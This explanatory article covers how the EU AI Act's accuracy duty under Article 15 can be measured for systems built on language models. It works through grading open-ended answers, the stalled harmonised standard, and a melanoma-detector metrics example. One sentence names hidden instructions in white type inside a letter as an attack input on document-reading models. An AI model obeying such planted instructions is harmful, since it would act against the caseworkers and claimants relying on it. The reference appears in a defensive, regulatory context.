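# How legal accuracy duties can be measured for general-purpose language models

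## What Article 15 requires and why open-ended text is hard to score

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates AI systems mainly by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to minimal or no risk. Most of the technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, the level below the bans. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one (Annex I). Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack.

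For software that sorts scanned forms by type, an obvious first measure of accuracy is the share of forms it sorts correctly. A language model writes open-ended text, so someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can measure its accuracy. The Act leaves most of that decision to the company that sells the system.

### The text of the duty

Paragraph 1 of Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). None of the article's five paragraphs contains a percentage or an error rate.

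The main guidance on what makes a level of accuracy "appropriate" is in the preamble, in *Recital 74* (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu), which ties the level to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The provider (whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name) defines the intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that advertises a tool for "any question about a claim" therefore sets itself a harder test than one that promises only to find dates and amounts. The provider does not control the state of the art, which for language models can change in months, so a level that was appropriate at launch may look poor two years later. No authority has yet had to apply the Article, so it is unclear whether the legal duty rises with the state of the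 art.

Paragraph 2 binds the Commission, the EU's executive, rather than companies. The Commission must work with metrology bodies, the organisations responsible for weights and measures, to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". Recital 74 mentions the EU's directives on weighing and measuring instruments alongside this duty. Text is harder to measure than weight. An inspector can test a shop scale with a certified one-kilogram weight, but there is no equivalent standard for scoring a paragraph of text.

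Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. A metric is the quantity being measured, such as the share of correct answers. No provision of the Article sets a threshold, which is the value the metric must reach to be acceptable.

Paragraph 4 covers robustness, which is roughly how well performance holds up when something goes wrong. Systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", for instance through backups. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which their own biased outputs become later inputs. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. For a language model that reads documents, such an input could be a letter with instructions hidden in white type.

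In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Under the amended Article 42, as published on EUR-Lex, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. There is no equivalent for accuracy yet. A harmonised European standard would provide one, because systems that follow it would be presumed to conform with the law, but the drafts are unfinished.

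*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers the instructions that the provider must write for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. They must state the accuracy level that the provider tested and that the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people.

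*Annex IV*, in the same European Commission text, governs the technical file that the provider keeps for the authorities. The file must contain the metrics, a description of the test data, test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and a description of "the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system". This last requirement is the closest these provisions come to regulating the choice of metric, because the provider must justify the metric it chooses. The instructions for use must give deployers the metric and the accuracy level, but they don't have to include the justification.

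According to the recitals of the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that currently involve an outside assessment body before sale. For all other Annex III uses, the provider picks the metric, runs the test and judges the result.

The most practical official guidance on that choice is a non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisory agency for AI. It recommends that providers derive their metrics from the system's intended purpose and the risks identified in their risk analysis. One of its two running examples is a system that separates false complaints from true ones. The provider in this example chooses the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the system rates a random false complaint as more likely to be false than a random true one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. This metric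 works because every complaint in the test set is labelled either true or false. The other example is a system for deciding on promotions. Neither example involves free text, so providers of systems that generate it have to extrapolate.

### When a general-purpose model is caught

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that others can build into their own systems. Large language models are the main example. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, not to models by themselves, so a general-purpose model becomes subject to it only indirectly, when someone builds it into a system with a high-risk use.

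Suppose a public authority uses a language model to help decide benefit claims. A caseworker types a question about a claimant, such as when her last job ended or whether anyone else in her household earns money. The model writes an answer from the payslips, letters and medical certificates in her file. A software company built this tool on a general-purpose model licensed from an AI developer, and tested the tool on 1,000 questions before selling it.

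Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, so the tool appears to be high-risk. The software company might invoke Article 6(3) of the Act, which exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work. That argument looks weak because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and because a caseworker who trusts the tool's answer may never check the payslip.

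The software company is therefore the system's provider and owes the accuracy duty, while the authority is the deployer. If the authority had built the tool itself, it would be both provider and deployer. The same is true if it uses an ordinary office chatbot for benefit decisions, because Article 25 makes whoever gives a system a high-risk purpose its new provider. The amended Article 25(2), in the EUR-Lex text, then requires the chatbot's original provider to inform the new one of "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying in advance that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, and chatbot companies have good reason to include this in their terms.

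The AI developer's own duties concern documentation far more than accuracy. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 53* requires the developer to document how it tested the model and what the evaluations showed, but it has to give those results only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. Its duty to the software company is vaguer. It must provide information that gives the company "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables it to comply with the Act. *Annex XII* sets the minimum content, which includes the tasks the model is for, its architecture and number of parameters, the maximum size of its inputs, and information about its training and test data, but no accuracy figure or evaluation result.

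The code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties, mainly adds a deadline. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must normally give system providers the documentation within 14 days. The code's documentation form has categories ranging from licensing to energy use, but none for accuracy at a task.

Developers of the most powerful models, those "with systemic risk", have further duties under Article 55. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) treats these duties separately from Article 15 because Article 55 regulates models, while Article 15 regulates systems. The evaluations that the code prescribes for such models test for large-scale dangers rather than, for example, how often a model misreads a payslip.

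The software company's best option is probably a contract with the model's developer. The amended Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the AI model inside it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and breaches can now draw fines. The agreement could well cover evaluation results. But those results would show how the model performs on the developer's own tests, while Annex IV requires the expected accuracy of the whole system in relation to its intended purpose, which the software company has to measure itself.

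### From when the duty applies

The accuracy duty in Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. Under Article 113, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) puts the delays at 16 and 12 months. According to the amending regulation's recitals, the dates moved because standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The Commission can also limit Articles 9 to 15, including the accuracy duty, for Annex I products whose own safety law protects people at least as well. Model developers' duties under Article 53 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025.

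Older systems get a grace period, which could cover the benefits tool. If the software company first sells the tool before 2 December 2027, Article 15 applies only once the tool's design changes significantly. However, the amended Article 111(2) on EUR-Lex requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The amended text does not settle whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one counts as a significant change. It plausibly does, in which case few tools of this kind would stay exempt for long.

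### Scoring 1,000 answers

For each of the 1,000 questions in the test, experienced caseworkers have written a reference answer, which counts as the correct one. Someone now has to compare the tool's answers with theirs.

Open-ended text is hard to score because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The reference answer to "When did the claimant's last job end?" is "31 March 2026", and the tool writes "Her contract ran out at the end of March this year." A program that looks for identical text marks this as an error. A program that looks for shared words can accept "The job did not end on 31 March 2026", which is false but contains the entire reference answer. So a person or a second language model (a model judge) has to grade the answers by meaning, and both make mistakes. Suppose 900 of the tool's 1,000 answers are right. A grader that rejects 4% of the right answers and accepts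 10% of the wrong ones will report 864 + 10 = 874 correct, or 87.4%. A laxer grader that rejects 1% and accepts 30% will report 891 + 30 = 921 correct, or 92.1%, for the same answers.

Many answers are also partly right. "Who lives in the household, and what does each of them earn?" may take four statements to answer, and the tool may get three of them right. Say that 700 answers are flawless, 200 have three correct statements out of four, and 100 are entirely wrong:

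- Counting only flawless answers gives 70%.
- Giving credit in proportion gives 700 + 150 = 850, or 85%.
- Counting every answer with something right in it gives 90%.

Any of these could go into the instructions for use under Article 15(3), as long as the provider names the metric. Recital 74 urges providers to avoid misleading statements, and a "90%" given without explanation would be hard to defend on that basis, but a recital cannot create an obligation by itself. None of the three rules handles omissions well either. For example, an answer that correctly lists the claimant and her two children but leaves out the adult son with a full-time job contains no false statement.

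A plain accuracy rate counts every error equally, however much harm it could do. Two tools that each make 50 errors in 1,000 answers both score 95%, even if one gets employers' names slightly wrong and the other overstates the claimant's savings in 20 of its 50 errors. Each of those 20 errors could lead a caseworker to refuse a benefit that someone needs for the rent. If a potential wrongful refusal weighs ten times as much as a trivial slip, the totals are 50 for the first tool and 30 + 200 = 230 for the second. The weight of ten is arbitrary, however. Understated savings cost the authority money, while overstated savings can lead to a claimant losing their home, and no statistical method can determine how to weigh one against the other. AESIA's advice to choose metrics with the identified risks in mind is useful, but it does not supply the weights.

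Errors can also be concentrated in one group of people. If 60 of the 1,000 questions concern claimants whose files contain foreign-language documents, and the tool gets 42 of those right, its accuracy for these claimants is 70%. If it gets 908 of the other 940 right (96.6%), its overall accuracy is still 95%. This is the only one of these difficulties that the Act addresses directly, through the group-specific figures in Article 13 and Annex IV.

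The hardest problem may be the questions that nobody tested. A form-sorting program has a fixed list of outputs, but users can type anything into a text box. The 1,000 test questions might all be about facts in the file, and within a month caseworkers may be using the tool to calculate back payments or to judge whether a claimant's story is consistent. The usual margin of error applies only to questions like those in the test. For 950 right answers out of 1,000, it is about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. If a fifth of the real questions are of a new kind on which the tool is right 70% of the time, overall accuracy falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, far outside the margin. The provider can write a narrow intended purpose, and Article 13 also obliges it to disclose risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but neither prevents caseworkers from asking the new kinds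 of question.

### Correctness, calibration and stability

Every figure so far has measured correctness, the share of answers that are right. Providers and researchers often report other measures of language models, and the different measures are easy to confuse.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Suppose the tool shows 90% confidence for 400 of its 1,000 answers. If 360 of those 400 are right, the tool is well calibrated at that level. If only 300 are right, it is overconfident, and a caseworker who double-checks only the low-confidence answers will miss 100 errors. A tool can be well calibrated and still be wrong too often to be useful. For example, a tool that always shows 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. AESIA notes that models do not always attach a usable level of confidence to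 their outputs, and in its guide it calls on providers to document the uncertainty.

Stability is whether the answers stay the same when they should. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question about the same file can produce different answers. Rephrasing the question or adding a badly scanned page can also change the answer. For an authority this is a problem in its own right, since two claimants with identical papers could get different decisions. Stability is comparatively easy to measure, because an evaluator can ask each question ten times and check whether the answers mean the same thing, without needing reference answers. A tool can repeat one mistake ten times, so consistent answers aren't necessarily correct. Inconsistency is better evidence, because it can reveal errors. If six of the ten answers give one end date for the job and four give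 another, at most six can be right.

Article 15 does not distinguish between correctness, stability and calibration. "Accuracy" most naturally means correctness. Paragraph 4 gives some basis for including stability, since it mentions "errors, faults or inconsistencies". Paragraph 1 perhaps does too, although "consistently" there refers to performance over the system's lifecycle rather than to repeated answers. The Article does not mention calibration. The nearest legal basis for it is Article 13, which requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. That is difficult when a confidence figure is wrong by 15 points, but a provider could declare 95% correctness and omit calibration without obviously breaching Article 15.

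## The Commission's request for an accuracy standard and the unfinished drafts

Since 1985, EU product law has left most technical detail to standards organisations. Legislators write broad "essential requirements", and experts write standards that show companies how to meet them. Article 15's "appropriate level of accuracy" is one of these requirements. The Commission has requested a standard for it, but as of December 2026 no draft appears to be public.

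### From a legal duty to a technical specification

A harmonised standard begins with a formal request from the Commission. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the text. The draft then goes to "enquiry", a consultation in which the national bodies and the public can comment, and normally to a formal vote. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and the request and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

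The standard has legal effect only once it is cited. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's FAQ on AI standards describes this "presumption of conformity" as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority has to disprove conformity. Today, the software company with the benefits tool would have to defend its choice of questions, its grading rule and its declared 95% without a standard to rely on. If it had followed a cited standard on all three, the authority would have to show why the tool still fell short of Article 15.

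However, the presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. Annex Z of each standard must match the standard's clauses to the Act and list any gaps. An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. Standards are voluntary, so a provider can ignore them and prove compliance another way.

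One AI standard, EN 18286, has reached this stage. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and controls its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication, and the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Following EN 18286 gives a provider no presumption about how accurate its system is.

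Existing international standards are only a partial substitute. The Commission had already examined and rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a quality management standard, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's in-house research service, explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. This difference also matters for accuracy, because the errors that cost an authority money differ from those that hurt claimants.

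### What section 2.6 asks for

The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), or Decision C(2025) 3871. It replaced a 2023 request and lists ten areas that need standards, including accuracy and robustness as separate items. Section 2.6 of Annex II sets out the specific requirements for accuracy in only four paragraphs.

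In the Commission's request, accuracy means a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". Section 2.6 distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy", which it treats as one of several possible metrics. The share of right answers, the figure most people would expect, is statistical accuracy.

The broader definition suits free text fairly well because it covers failures that a simple error count misses. For example, the household answer that omits the adult son fails at the task, although every statement in it is true. The drawback is that a lot depends on how the provider describes the task. A company can present the missing son as a minor gap if it describes its tool as "a search aid for claim files", but not if it promises "a complete picture of the household".

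Under the same section, the standard must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate the effectiveness of" their accuracy metrics and levels. Selecting and declaring them adds little to what Article 15(3) and Annex IV already require, but reliable measurement demands more. If the score depends on how strict the grader is, the provider can hardly call its measurement reliable until it has accounted for that strictness.

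How to validate a metric's effectiveness is less clear. Presumably the provider has to show that the metric detects the failures that matter, for instance by checking whether caseworkers make fewer wrong decisions with versions of the tool that score higher. Section 2.6 gives no method for this, but it does require attention to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That gives some support for weighting an overstated savings figure more heavily than a misspelt employer name.

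The first paragraph of section 2.6 requires the accuracy standard to support Article 15(3), the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics, although the duty to achieve an appropriate level is in Article 15(1). The second paragraph asks for specifications "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy", and another passage of the annex requires the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity standards to meet Article 15(1) together, so the Commission evidently wants both duties covered. But a cautious drafting committee could write a standard whose Annex Z lists only the declaration duty as covered. A provider that followed it would then have no presumption that its declared level is appropriate.

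The last paragraph calls for tools and metrics "specific to certain AI systems", measured against "suitably defined levels", but only "where justified". Accuracy is the only one of the ten areas whose own section contains such a clause. The Decision does not specify who judges whether a system-specific metric is justified, or by what test. In practice, JTC 21 will make the first judgement and the Commission will review it. Language models seem to be strong candidates for such metrics because the familiar metrics for classifiers fit them badly. According to the JRC brief, the standards should also work for high-risk systems that contain general-purpose models, even though the request does not cover the model developers' own duties.

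The annex also defines the "state of the art", to which the Act ties the appropriate level of accuracy. It means technical capability accepted as good practice, and it need not include research that is still experimental. This eases the demands on providers somewhat, because a new way of scoring language models would probably not become part of the state of the art as soon as a laboratory publishes it. It is hard to say how long that would take.

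### Two deadlines and an expiry date

Sources give different deadlines for the standards. Article 1 of the Decision gives 31 August 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to a working party of national governments, gives August 2026.

The text of the Decision is the better authority, but its deadline is strange. The Commission signed the Decision on 23 June 2025, which left CEN and CENELEC about ten weeks to finish standards that were already badly late. The Decision also gave them two months to submit a revised work programme, so the programme would have been due roughly a week before the finished standards. The presentation dates from 23 September 2025, after the Decision's deadline had passed. The presentation's date of August 2026 may have been the one everyone was working towards, or it may have been a mistake. CEN and CENELEC missed both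 dates for the accuracy standard.

The request expires on 28 February 2027, and the Decision does not cover what happens to work left unfinished by then. The Commission replaced an earlier request in 2025, partly because of delays, and it may well have to do so again.

### Where the accuracy draft went

Accuracy was originally part of a much larger document, the "AI trustworthiness framework", which was meant to answer five of the Commission's ten requests, those on record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that supports standards experts, called for specialists to help write the last two in *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. National experts received a working draft of the framework on 12 November 2024 and had until 10 December to comment, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness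 Framework* (2024).

The committee then split the framework. By May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* listed a separate Part 2 on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). ISS, the Serbian standards body, recorded that a comment period on this part closed on 6 January 2026. The record's stage code is for the preparatory phase, which comes before any public enquiry.

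The numbering changed in the following months. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. It lists no part on accuracy or robustness, but it covers only "major" standards. On 4 August 2026, DIN opened projects for Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. These are German mirror projects, which DIN uses to follow the European work, so the European projects may have started on a different day.

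The old number can still mislead people. A later DIN entry for Part 2 keeps the title "Accuracy and robustness" and offers a draft dated January 2027. But its abstract describes requirements for the transparency of AI systems, so the draft probably doesn't explain how to measure accuracy.

The only public description of Part 4, the part on accuracy, seems to be a two-sentence abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to the abstract, Part 4 will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for accuracy of AI systems" for organisations in any sector. The abstract for the transparency part is identical except for one word. Public sources therefore don't show whether Part 4 will contain a metric for free text, a minimum number of test questions or any threshold. Part 1, on logging, is much further along. CEN-CENELEC's draft of it, *AI trustworthiness framework*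 (2026), went to enquiry in May 2026.

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps take. CEN and CENELEC were about to open the enquiry on it in October 2025, and its citation took effect about a year later. If an accuracy draft entered enquiry in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, its citation would come around January 2028. The accuracy duty applies to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, so the benefits tool's provider would have to comply before it could rely on the standard. It would need to design its tests well before that December date.

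In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting the average time to set a standard from six years to four and letting companies use interim outputs as support for conformity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal may come too late for Part 4.

### Faster drafting and the objections to it

CEN and CENELEC had already taken exceptional measures of their own, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. In October 2025 their technical boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards also agreed to skip the formal vote when the enquiry on a draft is positive. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The announcement does not name the six drafts.

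The drawback of skipping the vote is that JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a statistician pointed out during the enquiry that a prescribed test was too small to detect poor results for claimants with foreign-language documents, the national bodies could still approve the draft. Providers could then follow the flawed test until a revision appeared, and they would have a presumption of conformity if the Commission cited the standard. The Commission's review would be the main safeguard against this.

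The small drafting group raises a question about who gets to decide. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, reports in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that the experts have had heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith sees a tension between speed and the need for technical soundness and broad consensus. CEN and CENELEC reply that the working groups still see each draft for final comments and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. That is a reasonable defence, but people have less influence when they comment on a nearly finished text than when they write it.

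The balance of interests in the committee was disputed even before these measures. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society. The European Commission, in its reply to the European Ombudsman, cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts use different categories, and "independents" could include some people the campaigners counted as consultants. Outsiders can't resolve the dispute because the members' affiliations are confidential.

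In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents. The Commission answered in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies access to cited standards. The Commission believes this ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, and that it must refuse access to them to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was less sure, noting in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not taken a position on preparatory documents.

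The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get more transparency from the standards bodies, and made non-binding suggestions for doing so. If JTC 21 considers an error limit for language models and drops it, the public may never learn who proposed it or why it failed.

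### Procedure or threshold

Many people expect the accuracy standard to prescribe only a procedure, in which the provider chooses a metric, justifies it, runs the test and documents the result. The strong but limited argument for this is that high-risk systems range from exam scoring to border control, so no single error rate could suit them all. The JRC brief acknowledges that it may be impossible to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says the standard should focus on general requirements that make the provider's own metrics and thresholds "demonstrably appropriate and effective".

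The request allows "process-based" specifications, but "where applicable" the standards must include "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for testing compliance. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that its final review checks that a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests are reproducible. When the Commission reviewed all the existing drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

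Another item on the checklist is that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the company or its competence. A purely procedural standard fits badly with this item. Yet section 2.6 calls for a standard "requiring providers to select" and declare metrics, which are actions by the company. The drafters probably have to combine the two, with steps for the provider to follow and a result that the system must show at the end.

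Different clauses for the benefits tool would meet these demands to very different degrees:

- "The provider shall select an appropriate metric and document its reasons." An auditor can verify that the document exists, but two auditors could easily disagree about whether the metric is appropriate.
- "The lower end of the 95% confidence interval shall not fall below the declared accuracy." With 950 right answers out of 1,000, the interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%, so the provider may declare 93% but not 95%. Anyone with the graded answers can check this.
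- "At least 90% of answers shall be correct." This looks like the most objective clause of all. But the stricter grader in the earlier example scored the tool at 87.4% and the laxer one at 92.1%, so the same answers would fail with one and pass with the other.

The second clause is objectively verifiable even though it is procedural, so a standard without a universal threshold can satisfy the request. The third clause is verifiable only if the standard also prescribes how to grade. Drafters who want a threshold for free text would therefore have to write a detailed grading procedure first.

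Standards can prescribe performance levels as well as procedure. Section 2.6 provides for system-specific metrics and "suitably defined levels" where they are justified, and a separate standard for one type of system could contain them. The international draft on evaluating language systems, ISO/IEC 23282, is one possible source of such metrics. A general standard could also set a relative threshold, for instance that the tool make serious errors no more often than experienced caseworkers who answer the same questions from the same files. This threshold would work for many kinds of system without a fixed percentage, but it would be expensive to test, and it would be undemanding wherever the caseworkers themselves do badly.

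However, no procedure can determine how many wrongful refusals of benefits are acceptable. The second clause would let a provider declare 60% accuracy as long as its test supports the figure. Someone has to decide that 60% is too low for this use, and there is disagreement about who that should be. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to decide how to interpret fundamental rights. This is a good reason for JTC 21 not to set such thresholds. But if the standard doesn't set them, the provider does, usually without an outside check before sale. A software company has even less legitimacy to make this decision than a committee that includes consumer groups and trade unions.

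The Commission could adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it left open issuing guidance in the meantime and reconsidering if the finished standards turn out to be inadequate.

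## A melanoma detector and the choices behind one accuracy figure

Even if the accuracy standard prescribes a procedure, the provider will still have to choose the numbers. These choices are easiest to follow in a system that outputs labels, because each label is either right or wrong. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of software that labels photographs of moles as "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer, or "benign". The paper identifies four choices that decide whether such a detector counts as accurate: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, how to measure them (on what data and with what allowance for uncertainty), and what score is good enough.

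A melanoma detector would very likely be high-risk under Annex I because it would be a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Industry associations wanted medical device law alone to govern such products, but the 2026 amendments did not go that far, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The overlap between the two sets of rules may still change. The European Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 on simplifying medical device law, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

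### Five metrics for the same moles

Suppose a clinic photographs 10,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas. A detector that always answers "benign" is right about 9,980 of them, so it is 99.8% accurate but finds no cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took the 99.8% figure from a news headline claiming that a real app had that accuracy "in ruling out cancer". The claim may refer to the share of the app's "benign" verdicts that are right, rather than its overall accuracy. The detector that always answers "benign" would score 99.8% on that measure too.

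A more useful detector flags 200 moles, 18 of them melanomas. It has 18 true positives (TP), 182 false positives (FP, the false alarms), 2 false negatives (FN, the missed melanomas) and 9,798 true negatives (TN). The common metrics all combine these four counts, except AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), which AESIA's provider chose for its complaints system. AUROC uses the scores a detector calculates before assigning a label.

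| Metric | Formula | Always "benign" | Useful detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined (0/0) | 18/200 = 9% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 18/20 = 90% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | share of melanoma–benign pairs in which the melanoma has the higher score, with ties counting half | 0.5 | depends on its scores |

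The useless detector scores highest on accuracy. Davenport (2025) makes the same point in *Symbolic Computation, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* with a cancer that affects 1% of people. A test that always says "no cancer" is wrong 1% of the time. A test that catches every case but also raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy people is wrong 1.98% of the time. Davenport convenes one of the working groups in JTC 21, so at least some of the people drafting the standards know the problem well.

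AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is when the disease is rare. If each melanoma scores higher than 98% of the benign moles, the AUROC is a high 0.98, but about 200 benign moles score higher than the melanomas. To catch all 20 melanomas, the clinic would have to flag about 220 moles, and 91% of the flags would be false alarms.

### Missed cancers against false alarms

A detector usually gives each mole a score and flags those above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more melanomas but raises more false alarms, so recall goes up and precision usually goes down. Suppose a lower cut-off let the useful detector find 19 melanomas instead of 18, but increased false alarms from 182 to 600. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is to miss a melanoma compared with sending a healthy person to a dermatologist.

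One way to express that judgement, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe, is to multiply the penalty for one kind of error by a factor U. If a missed melanoma counts U times as much as a false alarm, the total penalties are:

- 20U for the detector that always answers "benign"
- 2U + 182 for the useful detector with the higher cut-off
- U + 600 for the useful detector with the lower cut-off

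Plain accuracy sets U to 1, which gives the useless detector the lowest penalty, at 20 compared with 184 and 601. The useless detector remains best until U passes about 10. The higher cut-off is then best until U reaches 418. So a company that sells the detector with the higher cut-off is treating one missed melanoma as less bad than 418 unnecessary referrals, even if nobody at the company has thought about that number.

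Some people reject the idea of U altogether. According to the same paper, using it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system, which is ethically controversial. But the company has to pick a cut-off, and every cut-off implies a range for U, so refusing to name a value doesn't help it much.

Combined metrics such as F1 make the judgement harder to see. A detector that finds 10 of the 20 melanomas with 10 false alarms has an F1 of 0.5, and so does one that finds all 20 with 40 false alarms, but hardly any patient would be indifferent between them. A more general version, Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), gives recall more influence when β is above 1. However, the effect of β is not linear, so an auditor who sees only the final score would struggle to work out what the provider valued.

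Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore consider it more transparent to report the metrics separately. Annex IV explicitly requires separate figures for groups of people but not for different metrics, although Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning may apply to both. The provider still makes a value judgement when it sets a minimum for each metric, and those minimums have to be defended. If it requires a recall of at least 85% and a precision of at least 5%, the useful detector passes with a recall of 90% and a precision of 9%, and the detector that always answers "benign" fails.

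### Why 20 melanomas are too few

The useful detector found 18 of 20 melanomas, but with another 20 it might have found 15 or all of them. A confidence interval shows how much such luck could matter. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For an observed share p among n cases, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, recall lies between about 70% and 97%. The simpler plus-or-minus formula, which is fine for 950 right answers out of 1,000, gives 77% to 103% here, and no detector can find 103% of melanomas.

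The same test measures overall accuracy to within about 0.3 percentage points, because all 10,000 moles count toward it. The company could therefore declare a precise accuracy of 98.2% without knowing whether its detector misses three melanomas in ten or one in thirty-five.

The company would need roughly 140 melanomas to measure a recall of about 90% to within five points. At 2 melanomas per 1,000 moles, that means photographing about 70,000 moles. Adding known melanomas from hospital archives would be much cheaper and would work for recall, but it would inflate precision. In a test set of 200 melanomas and 200 benign moles, the same detector would flag 180 melanomas and about 4 benign moles, for a precision of 98%, compared with 9% in the clinic. A precision figure therefore means little unless the provider also states how common melanoma was in the test set.

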